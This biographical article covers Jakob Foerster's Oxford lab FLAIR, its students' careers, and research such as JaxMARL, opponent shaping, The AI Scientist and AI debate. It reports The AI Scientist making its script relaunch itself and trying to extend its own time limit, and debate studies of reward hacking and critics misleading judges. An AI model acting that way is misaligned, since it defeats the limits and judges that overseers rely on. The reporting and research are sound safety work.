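# Doctoral students and alumni of FLAIR, Jakob Foerster's Oxford AI lab, and their later careers

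## What FLAIR was and who counted as a member, 2021 to 2026

The Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR) was a research group in the University of Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. It took its first doctoral students in 2021 and merged with four other groups in June 2026 into a national laboratory, the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD). Jakob Foerster, an associate professor, led FLAIR throughout. The group studied reinforcement learning, often with several learning agents at once. Its former students and close collaborators have since gone to AI companies, AI safety research and university posts.

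Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. A program, called an agent, takes an action in an environment (a card game, a simulated robot, a market), receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) puts several agents in the same environment. This is much harder because each agent's environment includes the others, whose behaviour changes as they learn.

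Two problems in this field recur in Foerster's work. The first is zero-shot coordination, which means training an agent to cooperate with a partner it has never met. The usual test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The second problem is opponent shaping, in which an agent learns to choose its actions partly to influence how other learning agents update their behaviour in response.

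Foerster's earliest papers were in neuroscience, one on birdsong (2011) and one on how the bat brain encodes head direction (2015). He traces his start in machine learning to a cold email to the researcher Nando de Freitas, which he keeps on his website for applicants to learn from. He did his doctorate at Oxford in WhiRL, Shimon Whiteson's reinforcement learning group in the computer science department. According to his Oxford staff profile, *Jakob Foerster*, he interned at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind during his doctorate, then worked as a research scientist at Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in California, and joined Oxford's engineering department in autumn 2021.

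Three years later, in September 2024, he returned to FAIR, by then part of Meta AI, while keeping the Oxford post. In an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2025), *Deep RL and the future of AI*, Foerster said he went back because running a big lab left him too little room to get deep into any one problem, and because he wanted to support open science against "the accumulation of power in closed-source AI companies". Those companies include frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. As of January 2026, his own page listed a 50/50 split between Meta and Oxford.

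### Ways of belonging to the lab

The doctoral students Foerster supervised formed the core of FLAIR, and membership beyond that group was less clearly defined. Oxford calls its PhD a DPhil. Foerster told applicants to apply to both the engineering department and the AIMS CDT, a doctoral training programme in autonomous systems. He also warned them that funding was a recurring problem, especially for overseas students, and advised them to seek outside scholarships.

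More than one group may supervise an AIMS student, so it can be hard to say who was "in" FLAIR. FLAIR shared students with WhiRL, the Oxford Robotics Institute, and DARK, Tim Rocktäschel's group at University College London (UCL). A shared student could truthfully list either group as home, and might list different ones on different pages.

Other people had looser or shorter ties to FLAIR than these students. Postdocs held fixed-term research jobs after their doctorates. Visitors came for an agreed period and brought their own project; Foerster asked them for a CV, proposed dates and a research idea. Students on Oxford master's courses could write their theses with the group. Co-authors might have no formal tie to it. Foerster wrote in his invitation to visitors that FLAIR "collaborates extremely broadly which is part of the fun!", and the author lists support this.

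*JaxMARL*, a 2023 software paper by Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, has 21 authors. Twelve give the University of Oxford as their affiliation and six give UCL, with one each from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, the University of Maryland and the Technical University of Berlin. Nine are marked as core contributors, including seven from Oxford.

Chris Lu and Timon Willi, two of FLAIR's first doctoral students, are core contributors to the paper. So are the two lead authors, Alexander Rutherford and Benjamin Ellis, who came later and each also had ties to another group. Ellis appears on WhiRL's list of doctoral students, and Rutherford's co-authors include Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes of the Oxford Robotics Institute. Akbir Khan's listed affiliation is UCL. Christian Schroeder de Witt's is Oxford, but he did his doctorate in WhiRL, where Foerster had been a fellow student. Whiteson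 and Rocktäschel, who each ran their own group, are also authors.

So the "Oxford" affiliation on this paper covers a FLAIR student, the head of WhiRL and a roboticist, and the title page doesn't show who belonged to which lab. Co-authorship is therefore weak evidence of membership. Its absence is also weak evidence of non-membership, since Matthew Jackson, Michael Matthews and Michael Beukman belong in any account of the lab but are not among the 21.

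### What JaxMARL does

The paper is also representative of the lab's strengths. JAX is a Python library that compiles numerical code to run on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips. In older RL setups, the neural network ran on the GPU while the game or simulation ran on an ordinary processor, so data had to move between the two at every step. With JAX, a researcher can write the environment as GPU code too. This removes the data transfer and lets one command run thousands of copies of the game in parallel.

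Lu and colleagues had already done this for single agents in a 2022 project, PureJaxRL. JaxMARL extends the method to multiple agents. It contains JAX versions of eight families of environments and five standard learning algorithms behind one interface. Foerster had co-authored much of the work it rebuilds, including the StarCraft and Hanabi benchmarks and QMIX, one of the five algorithms.

Rutherford and colleagues report that a single training run with JaxMARL was about 14 times faster than with existing software on a set of simple two-dimensional tasks, and up to 31 times faster on SMAX, the library's simplified substitute for a popular StarCraft benchmark. Their much larger figure, a 12,500-times speed-up, is for many training runs in parallel on one chip.

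Another of their tests, with QMIX, shows most clearly how the large speed-up is calculated. JaxMARL finished 1,024 separate training runs in 198.4 seconds, or about a fifth of a second per run. The older library, PyMARL, needed an hour and ten minutes for one run, which makes JaxMARL roughly 21,500 times faster per run. The fifth of a second is an average across the whole batch, and a single run of this type of algorithm on the same kind of task takes JaxMARL 130 seconds. Researchers can therefore try a thousand random seeds or settings in little more time than one run takes.

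With only one copy of the game running, the JAX version of a simple particle task is about fifteen times slower than the original, at 5,500 steps per second against 83,000. With 10,000 copies running, it reaches 40 million steps per second. Nearly all the gain comes from running many copies at once, so it benefits people whose experiments can do that.

In the StarCraft comparison, SMAX has different opponents and dynamics from the benchmark it replaces, as the team acknowledges, so the factor of 31 compares two similar games rather than the same game on two machines. The team did, however, check its version of Hanabi against 10,000 recorded sequences of play from the original code, and the states and scores matched.

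Rutherford and colleagues cite a survey of 75 recent MARL papers, half of which tested their method in only one environment and a further 30% in two. Slow software was part of the reason. In his interview with Cashin-Garbutt, Foerster put the gain from the new tools at around 1,000 times "with academic scale", and said that a few GPUs were now enough for questions that used to take a whole data centre. His figure is for work run in parallel, but it explains how doctoral students could run as many experiments as only companies had managed before, and why so many of FLAIR's students learned to write this kind of code.

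Rutherford and colleagues posted the preprint on 16 November 2023 and last revised it on 2 November 2024. They then presented the paper in the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS 2024, one of the main machine learning conferences.

### The merger into BOLD

On 23 June 2026 the British government's research funder, UKRI, announced two new AI laboratories with up to £60 million between them over six years. UCL leads one, and Oxford leads the other, BOLD, with Foerster as director and UCL and Imperial College London as partners. In the University of Oxford's announcement, *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab*, the academic leads at the three universities pledged to "combine their individual labs" and run BOLD as one body. Its research programme covers ways to train AI other than backpropagation (the standard method for adjusting neural networks), AI that works with people, and robots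 that learn under real-world limits.

Five groups took part: FLAIR and WhiRL from Oxford, DARK and Laura Toni's group LASP from UCL, and Antoine Cully's robotics group AIRL from Imperial. WhiRL's list of past members includes Foerster as a doctoral student and Rocktäschel, the head of DARK, as a postdoc, so the heads of FLAIR, DARK and WhiRL had once worked together at WhiRL.

Ntumba reported in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD* that BOLD's share of the money is £30 million, but most of that is conditional. UKRI committed around £8 million to each lab at the start and made the rest depend on an assessment in autumn 2026. The University of Oxford also described an initial £8 million, with "the potential to receive a further £22 million", in a job advertisement that closed on 15 September.

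The condition dates from the original call for bids, UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, which offered an 18-month research grant and a separate six-year training grant, with a review before any extension. As of 6 December 2026, a search found no published result of UKRI's assessment, so £22 million of the £30 million is still only planned.

Oxford's announcement set BOLD's first intake at 12 fellows and 18 doctoral students. The fellowships are for senior researchers with their own track records. The advertisement offered them for twelve months, which is short for people meant to help direct a six-year lab. UKRI set aside £2 million per lab for at least ten doctoral students, and companies including Iconic and Lendable are paying for others. Oxford expects BOLD to have more than 80 researchers in all, which makes it different from a group around one professor.

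Foerster wrote in a post about the merger that FLAIR "is no more". The University of Oxford has been less definite. Its article *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call*, online in September 2026, states in the present tense that BOLD "connects" FLAIR and the four other groups "into a single lab". Both accounts describe a single lab, and Foerster is the better witness on whether his own group still exists, so June 2026 is a sound end date for the name FLAIR.

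Students who were halfway through a DPhil in June 2026 continued their degrees at Oxford, often with the same supervisor, in a lab with a new name. Some of them helped bring about the change. Samson Donick, a DPhil student, played a leading part in canvassing companies for support. FLAIR is still the correct name for the lab where people who had already left did their studies.

### How to date a position

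Most of the available information about these careers comes from four kinds of public record: personal websites, university pages, thesis records and employers' pages. These sources are unreliable in different ways, and the records of Foerster's own career contain examples of most of these problems.

Personal pages are the fullest sources but the least reliable on dates, because people tend to update them when looking for a job and neglect them afterwards. Foerster's page labels both his list of publications and his CV "stale (by design)". A page that listed him as half-time at Meta in January 2026 is good evidence for that month but much weaker evidence for the following December, particularly because he had a new national laboratory to run in between.

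University pages are more authoritative but often give no dates. WhiRL lists Ellis, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster together as DPhil students, although Foerster had finished and become a professor by the time Ellis was publishing with him. The list shows that each of them belonged to the group, but not when they belonged or who else supervised them.

A thesis record covers less but is more reliable. It gives the author, the degree and usually the year, and it often lists the supervisors, so it is the best available check on whether someone was a FLAIR student or a frequent guest. It doesn't cover later careers. The strongest source for those is an employer's own page or a paper that lists the employer as the person's affiliation, though a paper can appear months after the work was done and sometimes after the author has left that employer.

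Internships cause the most confusion. AI companies regularly take on doctoral students for a few months, often as "student researchers", before they return to the university. In an older profile, Oxford describes Foerster as having been an intern at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind. In a newer one, it says he "spent time at" the same three companies. Both are true, but a reader who saw only the newer wording could easily mistake the internships for regular jobs. The same mistake is easy to make with his students, several of whom were listed with a company affiliation well before they finished at Oxford.

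Some people have no recorded next post. They may have joined a company that publishes nothing about its staff, taken time off, or never updated their page, so the gap is not evidence of where they went.

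## The first students: Chris Lu, Timon Willi and the link to Sakana AI, 2021 to 2026

Chris Lu and Timon Willi wrote one of FLAIR's best-known early papers together. Lu then worked on programs that invent learning algorithms, and later on one that writes whole research papers. He left for OpenAI after three years. Willi continued to work on reinforcement learning and deposited a thesis in March 2026.

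Lu graduated from UC Berkeley and worked as a researcher at Covariant.ai before coming to Oxford. According to Lu's website, Lu started the DPhil in October 2021, interned on DeepMind's Discovery Team from June 2022 and at the Tokyo company Sakana AI from May 2024, and joined OpenAI full-time in October 2024. Lu describes interning at DeepMind and Sakana AI "as a research scientist", so it is easy to mistake either company for a former employer.

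The OpenAI entry is the most recent dated one on the site, and a search in December 2026 found no later move. Lu probably still worked at OpenAI then, but only the start date is well documented. Lu refers to the DPhil in the past tense but gives no date for the thesis.

Willi took a master's degree in artificial intelligence at the Università della Svizzera italiana, then worked as a research scientist at Nnaisense, a company that applied deep learning to industrial problems. Willi was also at the Vector Institute and the University of Toronto before Oxford, and interned at Google DeepMind in Montreal during the doctorate. Oxford's record of the thesis, *Intelligent interaction at scale*, lists Foerster as supervisor and 8 March 2026 as the deposit date. A search in December 2026 found no public record of Willi's next post.

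### Model-Free Opponent Shaping

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) is about what happens when two learning programs with conflicting interests keep meeting. Its main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. In the paper's version, each player scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 0 and the other −3. A player therefore scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. In the iterated game, the same players meet repeatedly and remember past moves, so they can reward and punish each other. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

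Ordinary learning algorithms do badly at this. A "naive learner" plays an episode, finds the small change to its own policy that would have raised its score, makes that change and repeats. It treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. Two naive learners end up defecting almost constantly, scoring about −1.98 each.

Foerster's earlier method, LOLA (2018), calculates how the opponent's next update will depend on the agent's current policy and adjusts that policy accordingly. This requires knowledge of the opponent's learning rule, and the method looks only about one update ahead. It also assumes that the opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other.

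Lu and Willi's method, M-FOS, turns the learning process itself into a longer game, the meta-game:

1. The state of the meta-game is the pair of policies that the two players used in the last episode.
2. M-FOS chooses the policy it will use for the whole of the next episode. This counts as one move.
3. The players play the episode, and M-FOS's total score in it is the reward for that move.
4. The opponent updates its policy by its usual rule, and the cycle starts again.

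After 100 episodes, the training procedure adds up M-FOS's rewards and adjusts M-FOS to increase the total. A policy that loses points in episode 5 is worth choosing if it makes the opponent more cooperative in the 95 that follow. M-FOS does not need the opponent's learning rule, because it learns by trial and error how the opponent reacts.

These are the average scores that Lu and colleagues report for the iterated prisoner's dilemma:

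| Match-up | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS against a naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS against LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| LOLA against a naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS against M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |
| LOLA against LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |

The naive learner averages −2.14. A player who always defects averages at least −2, so the learner would have done better by defecting throughout. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner is cooperating, then alternates between a greedy strategy and outright defection. The learner changes its policy in small steps, so it always adapts a little late.

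M-FOS still averaged −0.71 against a stronger opponent that was given its next policy in advance and computed a near-perfect reply. It used a strategy close to "zero-determinant extortion", a family of strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson derived in 2012. The extortioner cooperates just often enough that cooperating is the other player's best reply, and keeps most of the gain. Lu and colleagues believed M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to find such a strategy unaided.

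For each match-up, the table reports the better result from two ways of training M-FOS, and the appendix lists the results separately. With PPO, a standard RL algorithm, M-FOS and LOLA scored about the same, at −1.03 and −1.02. M-FOS learned to exploit LOLA only when trained with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many randomly altered copies. Against the naive learner, M-FOS did better with PPO; with the genetic algorithm, the naive learner scored −1.69.

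To get two M-FOS agents to cooperate, the team also had to train them in stages. Neither agent has a model of the other, so the outcome of training them together depends heavily on where they start. The team first trained each agent against naive learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents. Agents that had begun by exploiting weaker players settled into something close to tit-for-tat with each other.

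M-FOS lost one contest outright, against LOLA in Chicken, where players lose 100 points each if both drive straight ahead. LOLA scored 0.87 and M-FOS scored −0.94. LOLA commits to driving straight after a single update, while M-FOS had to begin with a random policy. When the team let M-FOS choose its opening policy, it won by 0.5 to −1.5. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96.

The largest test was the Coin Game, played on a three-by-three grid. A player earns one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. The players here are neural networks too large to use directly as the state of a game, so M-FOS works from a record of the previous episode. Playing against a PPO learner, M-FOS scored 44.26 and the learner scored −24.62. Two M-FOS agents playing each other scored 20.56 each, compared with 4.25 each for two PPO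 learners.

Lu and colleagues suggested that M-FOS could also shape trading models, recommendation systems and "any system trained on real-world data", which would make it a possible means of attack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) includes it as a case study and notes that it steers opponents over long periods without access to their learning rules.

### What Willi did next

In another 2022 paper, Willi and two joint first authors addressed LOLA's false assumption about its opponent. Their method, COLA, looks for a pair of learning rules in which each player correctly predicts how the other will update. COLA therefore corrects LOLA's model of the opponent, while M-FOS avoids the problem by not using one.

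Willi developed Shaper with Akbir Khan, Newton Kwan and others for longer and more complicated games. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), they tested it on matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Shaper won 0.9 points per step from a naive learner. An earlier method with only one step of memory won almost nothing, because an opponent can always break even by switching to random play between episodes. Shaping such an opponent requires a longer memory of its behaviour.

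In the same paper, Khan, Willi and Kwan found that the Coin Game permits very simple shaping strategies, and that an experienced agent could hold back a new one just by reaching every coin first. This weakens the Coin Game result, because a high score is poor evidence that a method can handle complicated opponents.

The second half of Willi's thesis concerns the size of the networks inside a single agent. In most of machine learning, bigger networks perform better, but in RL they often don't. Willi and colleagues found that performance rose with size in one major class of RL algorithms when they used "mixture of experts" designs, which divide a network into parts that specialise. This work probably grew out of the Montreal internship, since Pablo Samuel Castro of Google DeepMind's Montreal team co-wrote both papers on it.

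### Lu's route to automated research

Lu's other line of work depended on speed. PureJaxRL, the single-agent forerunner of JaxMARL, runs the entire training process, both the learning algorithm and the environment, on the chip. Lu publicized it in a blog post in April 2023, but had already used the approach in a 2022 paper that needed a very large number of training runs.

*Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) has Lu and Jakub Grudzien Kuba as joint first authors. People had designed the standard reinforcement learning algorithms by hand, and Lu and Kuba wanted a computer to search for a better one. An unrestricted search would mostly turn up rules that don't work, so they limited it to mirror learning, a family of algorithms with a mathematical guarantee that Kuba had helped to develop.

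In mirror learning, an agent picks the new policy that maximises the expected value of its actions minus a penalty, called the drift function, for moving away from the old policy. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) lists the three conditions the drift function must meet: it is never negative, it is zero when the policy hasn't changed, and its slope is also zero at that point. Any drift function that meets them gives an algorithm that, in theory, improves steadily and converges on the best possible return. PPO is one such algorithm, as Matthew Jackson, Lu and others explain in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024).

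Lu and Kuba made the penalty a small neural network, built so that the conditions held whatever its weights were. They made many slightly different copies of it, trained an agent from scratch with each, and measured each agent's final performance. They then moved the weights towards those of the copies that had produced the best agents, and repeated the process. Each measurement required a full training run, which was practical only because their code could train hundreds of agents a minute. After studying what the network had learned, they wrote a short formula that imitates it, which is the "discovered" algorithm of the title.

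In June 2024, a month into the Sakana AI internship, Lu and colleagues published DiscoPOP, which replaced the evolving network with a large language model. The model proposed new rules for training other language models and wrote them as code. People still chose the problem, designed the tests and wrote the paper.

### The AI Scientist

Two months later, *The AI Scientist* (2024) gave the language model those tasks as well. Chris Lu shared first authorship with Cong Lu of the University of British Columbia (UBC) and Robert Lange of Sakana AI. Foerster, Jeff Clune of UBC and David Ha of Sakana AI supervised the work.

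The first version started from a template, a small working experiment that a person had written, such as training a tiny language model on Shakespeare. The system proposed variations on it, rated each from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searched a database of papers to discard ideas too close to existing work. It then planned up to five experiments and edited the code to run them. When the code crashed, the system read the error message and tried again, up to four times. It kept notes on the results, wrote them up as a conference-style paper, and passed this to an automated reviewer, also built on a language model.

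Sakana AI put the cost at about $15 per paper when it announced the system in August 2024. The company acknowledged that the system couldn't see its own graphs, sometimes implemented its ideas wrongly or compared them unfairly with older methods, and had trouble telling which of two numbers was larger. On one run, it edited its code so that the script launched itself repeatedly. On another, when an experiment hit the time limit, it tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. Sakana AI's answer was to run the system in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the computer, which limits the damage from such behavior but doesn't make it less likely.

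A more general objection was that cheap automated papers would overwhelm reviewers. The developers agreed this was a risk and called for clear labelling of AI-written papers and shared rules on how to treat them.

The second version needed no template and wrote its code from scratch. It explored many variants of an experiment in parallel and dropped the unpromising ones. Each paper took from several hours to more than 15. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes both versions and a test with human reviewers. With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three papers written by the system to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the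 other two fell short.

The team withdrew the successful paper, as planned, and the organisers said they would "in all likelihood" have accepted it. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes this as the first fully AI-authored paper "clearing formal academic scrutiny", which is generous for the first round of review at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. Only one of the team's three papers passed, a lower rate than the workshop's, even though people had picked the most promising results at each stage. Lu and colleagues reply that without this selection the same papers would still have been produced, but as part of a larger set and at a higher total cost. This is a fair defence of the claim that the AI wrote the papers, but it also means that a paper good enough to pass costs much more than an average one. The team itself judged that one of the three met the workshop's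 standard and none met the main conference's.

Their evidence that the system is improving relies on the automated reviewer, which scored papers higher as the team switched to newer language models. Lu and colleagues report that this reviewer is about as accurate as human reviewers, at 69% against 66%. Each figure is the average of the success rates on papers that deserved acceptance and papers that deserved rejection. The automated reviewer wrongly accepted 45% of the papers it should have rejected, against 17% for human reviewers, who more often turned down good papers. This leniency doesn't undermine the upward trend, but it weakens the team's claim that papers written with recent models "approach borderline acceptability" for workshops, because that claim is based on the automated reviewer's scores.

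The AI-written paper reported that a particular technique failed to improve how neural networks learn. *Nature*'s editors called this "unusually underwhelming" in an editorial that also appeared as The Point's *AI scientists are changing research institutions!* (2026). They explained that they were interested in how the work was done. The system could still do only computer-based research. Clune's next goal, according to UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), was communities of AI agents that build on each other's discoveries. Foerster expected something similar on a smaller scale. He suggested in the January 2025 interview with Cashin-Garbutt that if neuroscience supplied the next breakthrough in machine learning, a machine would carry out the large experiment to develop it.

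The *Nature* results come from models from mid-2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what such a system could do by the end of 2026.

### Who belonged to FLAIR and who to Sakana AI

Only Chris Lu and Foerster have a FLAIR affiliation on the *Nature* paper. Lange lists only Sakana AI, while Cong Lu lists Sakana AI, UBC and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Lange often co-wrote papers with FLAIR students, including JaxMARL, and had published with Chris Lu by 2023, but nothing in these records shows that either Lange or Cong Lu was a member of the lab.

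According to the paper's statement of contributions, Chris Lu had the original idea for The AI Scientist and built the first working system. Cong Lu also helped start the project, suggested using existing coding agents to run the experiments, and obtained ethical approval for the workshop test. Lange built core parts of the automated reviewer and ran the experiments that generated papers for the workshop. Yutaro Yamada of Sakana AI programmed the version without templates. Foerster gave advice and feedback and helped with the writing. So although Sakana AI announced the system as a collaboration with FLAIR, Chris Lu did most of the lab's share of the work.

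The *Nature* paper came out 17 months after Chris Lu started at OpenAI, but it lists Lu's affiliations as Sakana AI and FLAIR and doesn't mention the OpenAI job. It describes Lu and five others as "employees of or consultants for Sakana AI", without separating the two groups or giving dates. The affiliations most likely reflect where Lu did the work in 2024, and are weak evidence that Lu had a permanent job at Sakana AI or went back there.

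## Associates from other groups who went into AI safety and academic posts: Akbir Khan and Christian Schroeder de Witt

Akbir Khan and Christian Schroeder de Witt wrote papers with FLAIR's first students but took their doctorates in other groups, Khan a PhD in UCL's DARK group and Schroeder de Witt a DPhil in WhiRL. Both went on to work on AI safety, Khan at Anthropic and Schroeder de Witt as head of a research group in Oxford's engineering department. Alexandra Souly, a UCL master's student who worked on JaxMARL, joined the British government's AI Safety Institute.

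### Khan's tie to FLAIR and move to Anthropic

Khan's closest link to the lab is through opponent shaping. Khan, Willi and Newton Kwan were joint first authors of *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, with Lu and Foerster among the co-authors. Khan also contributed to JaxMARL, though not as a core contributor.

On its member list, UCL DARK Lab names Foerster as co-adviser of two other doctoral students, Jonathan Cook and Sam Coward, but not of Khan, whose advisers were Tim Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette. Khan regularly co-authored papers with FLAIR's students, but nothing in these records suggests a formal place in the lab.

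The same list dates Khan's PhD from 2021 to 2025 and gives the next post as member of technical staff at Anthropic, a title AI companies use for both researchers and engineers. Khan must have started there before the PhD ended, and so by 2025 at the latest, but neither page gives the month. The evidence is *Akbir Khan*, a first-person profile for MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. It describes Khan as both an Anthropic employee and a PhD candidate, and it mentions an award from July 2024, so it is no older than that. A search in December 2026 found no later move.

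Khan had earlier built machine learning systems at the companies Tractable and Spherical Defence Labs, and assessed grants for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Khan's main subject is scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Khan approaches it mainly as a problem in multi-agent learning, and Khan's best-known result comes from an experiment in which two language models argue with each other.

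### The debate experiment

AI companies train language models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers, which works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method for when they can't, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws.

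*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this with language models as the debaters. Khan led the project and shared first authorship with John Hughes and Dan Valentine. Four of the ten authors already worked at Anthropic, which Khan later joined. The paper won a Best Paper award at ICML 2024, one of the main machine learning conferences.

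The experiment needed questions with known answers and a judge who knew less than the debaters. The team took hard reading comprehension questions about science-fiction stories, typically around 7,000 tokens long (roughly 5,000 words). The debaters could read the story and the judge could not. For each question, the team kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. A debate then went as follows:

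1. Each debater received one of the two answers to defend, whether or not it was correct.
2. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds.
3. The debaters could quote from the story. A program checked every quotation against the text and told the judge which ones were genuine.
4. The judge read the whole exchange and chose an answer.

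The main comparison was with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, wrong half the time, while the judge asks it questions. The team also tested judges with no help at all, and model judges who had the full story. These are the shares of questions that each kind of judge got right:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
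| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |

The 89% comes from an earlier study of the same set of questions. Khan and colleagues treat it as a minimum, because they kept only questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Debate added 28 percentage points for both kinds of judge. However, the team recruited 30 human judges, trained them, and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their choices best. People without that training might do worse.

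The paper's title refers to a further result, that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The team made the debaters more persuasive by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and letting another model choose the most convincing, which requires no knowledge of the right answer. This helped the judges because the debater with the correct answer gained more from the extra skill. More persuasive consultants, however, made the judges less accurate. The team suspected that the models already argued well for correct answers, and so had more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones.

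This is a serious point against ordinary training on human approval, which resembles consultancy because a model earns reward for convincing a person and nobody argues the other side.

Human judges who could question the debaters between rounds were no more accurate than those who just read the transcript, though Khan and colleagues had expected the questions to help. Discarding answers that human judges had given with less than 75% confidence was more useful. It left 65% of the questions, and the judges had got 94% of those right. Most of the mistakes in debates came from the debater with the correct answer, who had usually chosen poor quotations.

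The experiment has important limits. The judge couldn't see the story but was otherwise as capable as the debaters, whereas a future AI system might reason better than its supervisor, and genuine quotations wouldn't help much with that gap. The result also depended heavily on the quotation checker, because without it a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell. Finally, the companies that built these models had trained them in ways that favour honesty, so debate might work less well with a model that is trying to deceive.

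### Debate research in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers mostly dropped the hidden story, which makes the test harder for debate because the debaters can no longer help just by passing on facts that the judge hasn't seen. Zachary Kenton and others found in 2024 that debate helped much less without it. In 2025, Joshua Engels and others compared debate with three other oversight games and found that debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method got worse as the gap widened.

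In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate helps. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, and in the other two it made no difference.

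The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of repeating them. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so a single critique would work about as well and use less computation. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

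People seem to benefit from debate more reliably than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on scientific topics that few of them knew, such as mirror life. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy did not improve it.

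Random guessing would score 50%, so 58% is still modest. The starting figure was low partly because the team arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Weighted voting among several human judges raised accuracy more, from 46% to 65%.

Among the AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's score from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models started with far less room to improve than the people did, so the comparison between humans and AI is less clear than the title suggests.

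The 2018 proposal aimed to train models to debate, but none of these experiments did so. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Their model solved maths problems, and a weaker model judged the solutions and set the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell, a problem known as reward hacking.

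The team then trained the same model to play the critic as well, rewarding it for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. The critic raised the peak only slightly, but it also kept accuracy near that peak as training went on. This is the bigger advantage, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

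Debate worked in this experiment only after the team limited the length of critiques. Without a limit, the critic wrote ever longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They used limits of up to 150 words, the same figure Khan's team had used for its debaters. They acknowledge that such limits can stop a critic from explaining a real error properly. They cite a 2026 study by Wells and others in which the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections.

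One of their tests is relevant to Khan's worry about dishonest models. They prompted the model to behave badly, but training still made it more accurate, and the results were better with debate than without a critic. This is encouraging, but a model following instructions to misbehave is probably easier to correct than one that has learned to deceive for its own ends.

### Christian Schroeder de Witt and the Oxford Witt Lab

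Schroeder de Witt had worked with Foerster since before FLAIR existed, when both were students in WhiRL. They were joint first authors on a 2019 paper about how cooperating agents can use knowledge they all share. Schroeder de Witt then co-wrote the paper on M-FOS, the opponent-shaping method, with Lu, Willi and Foerster, and contributed to JaxMARL. He and Foerster also co-wrote a 2024 paper on detecting when an RL agent faces conditions unlike those it trained on.

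These papers make him one of the lab's closest collaborators. His university profile lists no postdoctoral post, in FLAIR or elsewhere, so his path from DPhil to his own group is only partly documented. He taught machine learning as a stipendiary lecturer at St Catherine's College, Oxford, and gave classes for the AIMS doctoral programme, but the profile gives no dates for either role.

The University of Oxford profile *Christian Schroeder de Witt* gives his titles as "Associate Member of Faculty" and "Principal Investigator" of the Oxford Witt Lab (OWL) in the Department of Engineering Science. A principal investigator leads a research project or group and is responsible for its grants. The profile doesn't list him as a professor, though the first title is easily confused with associate professor, the post Foerster held in the same department.

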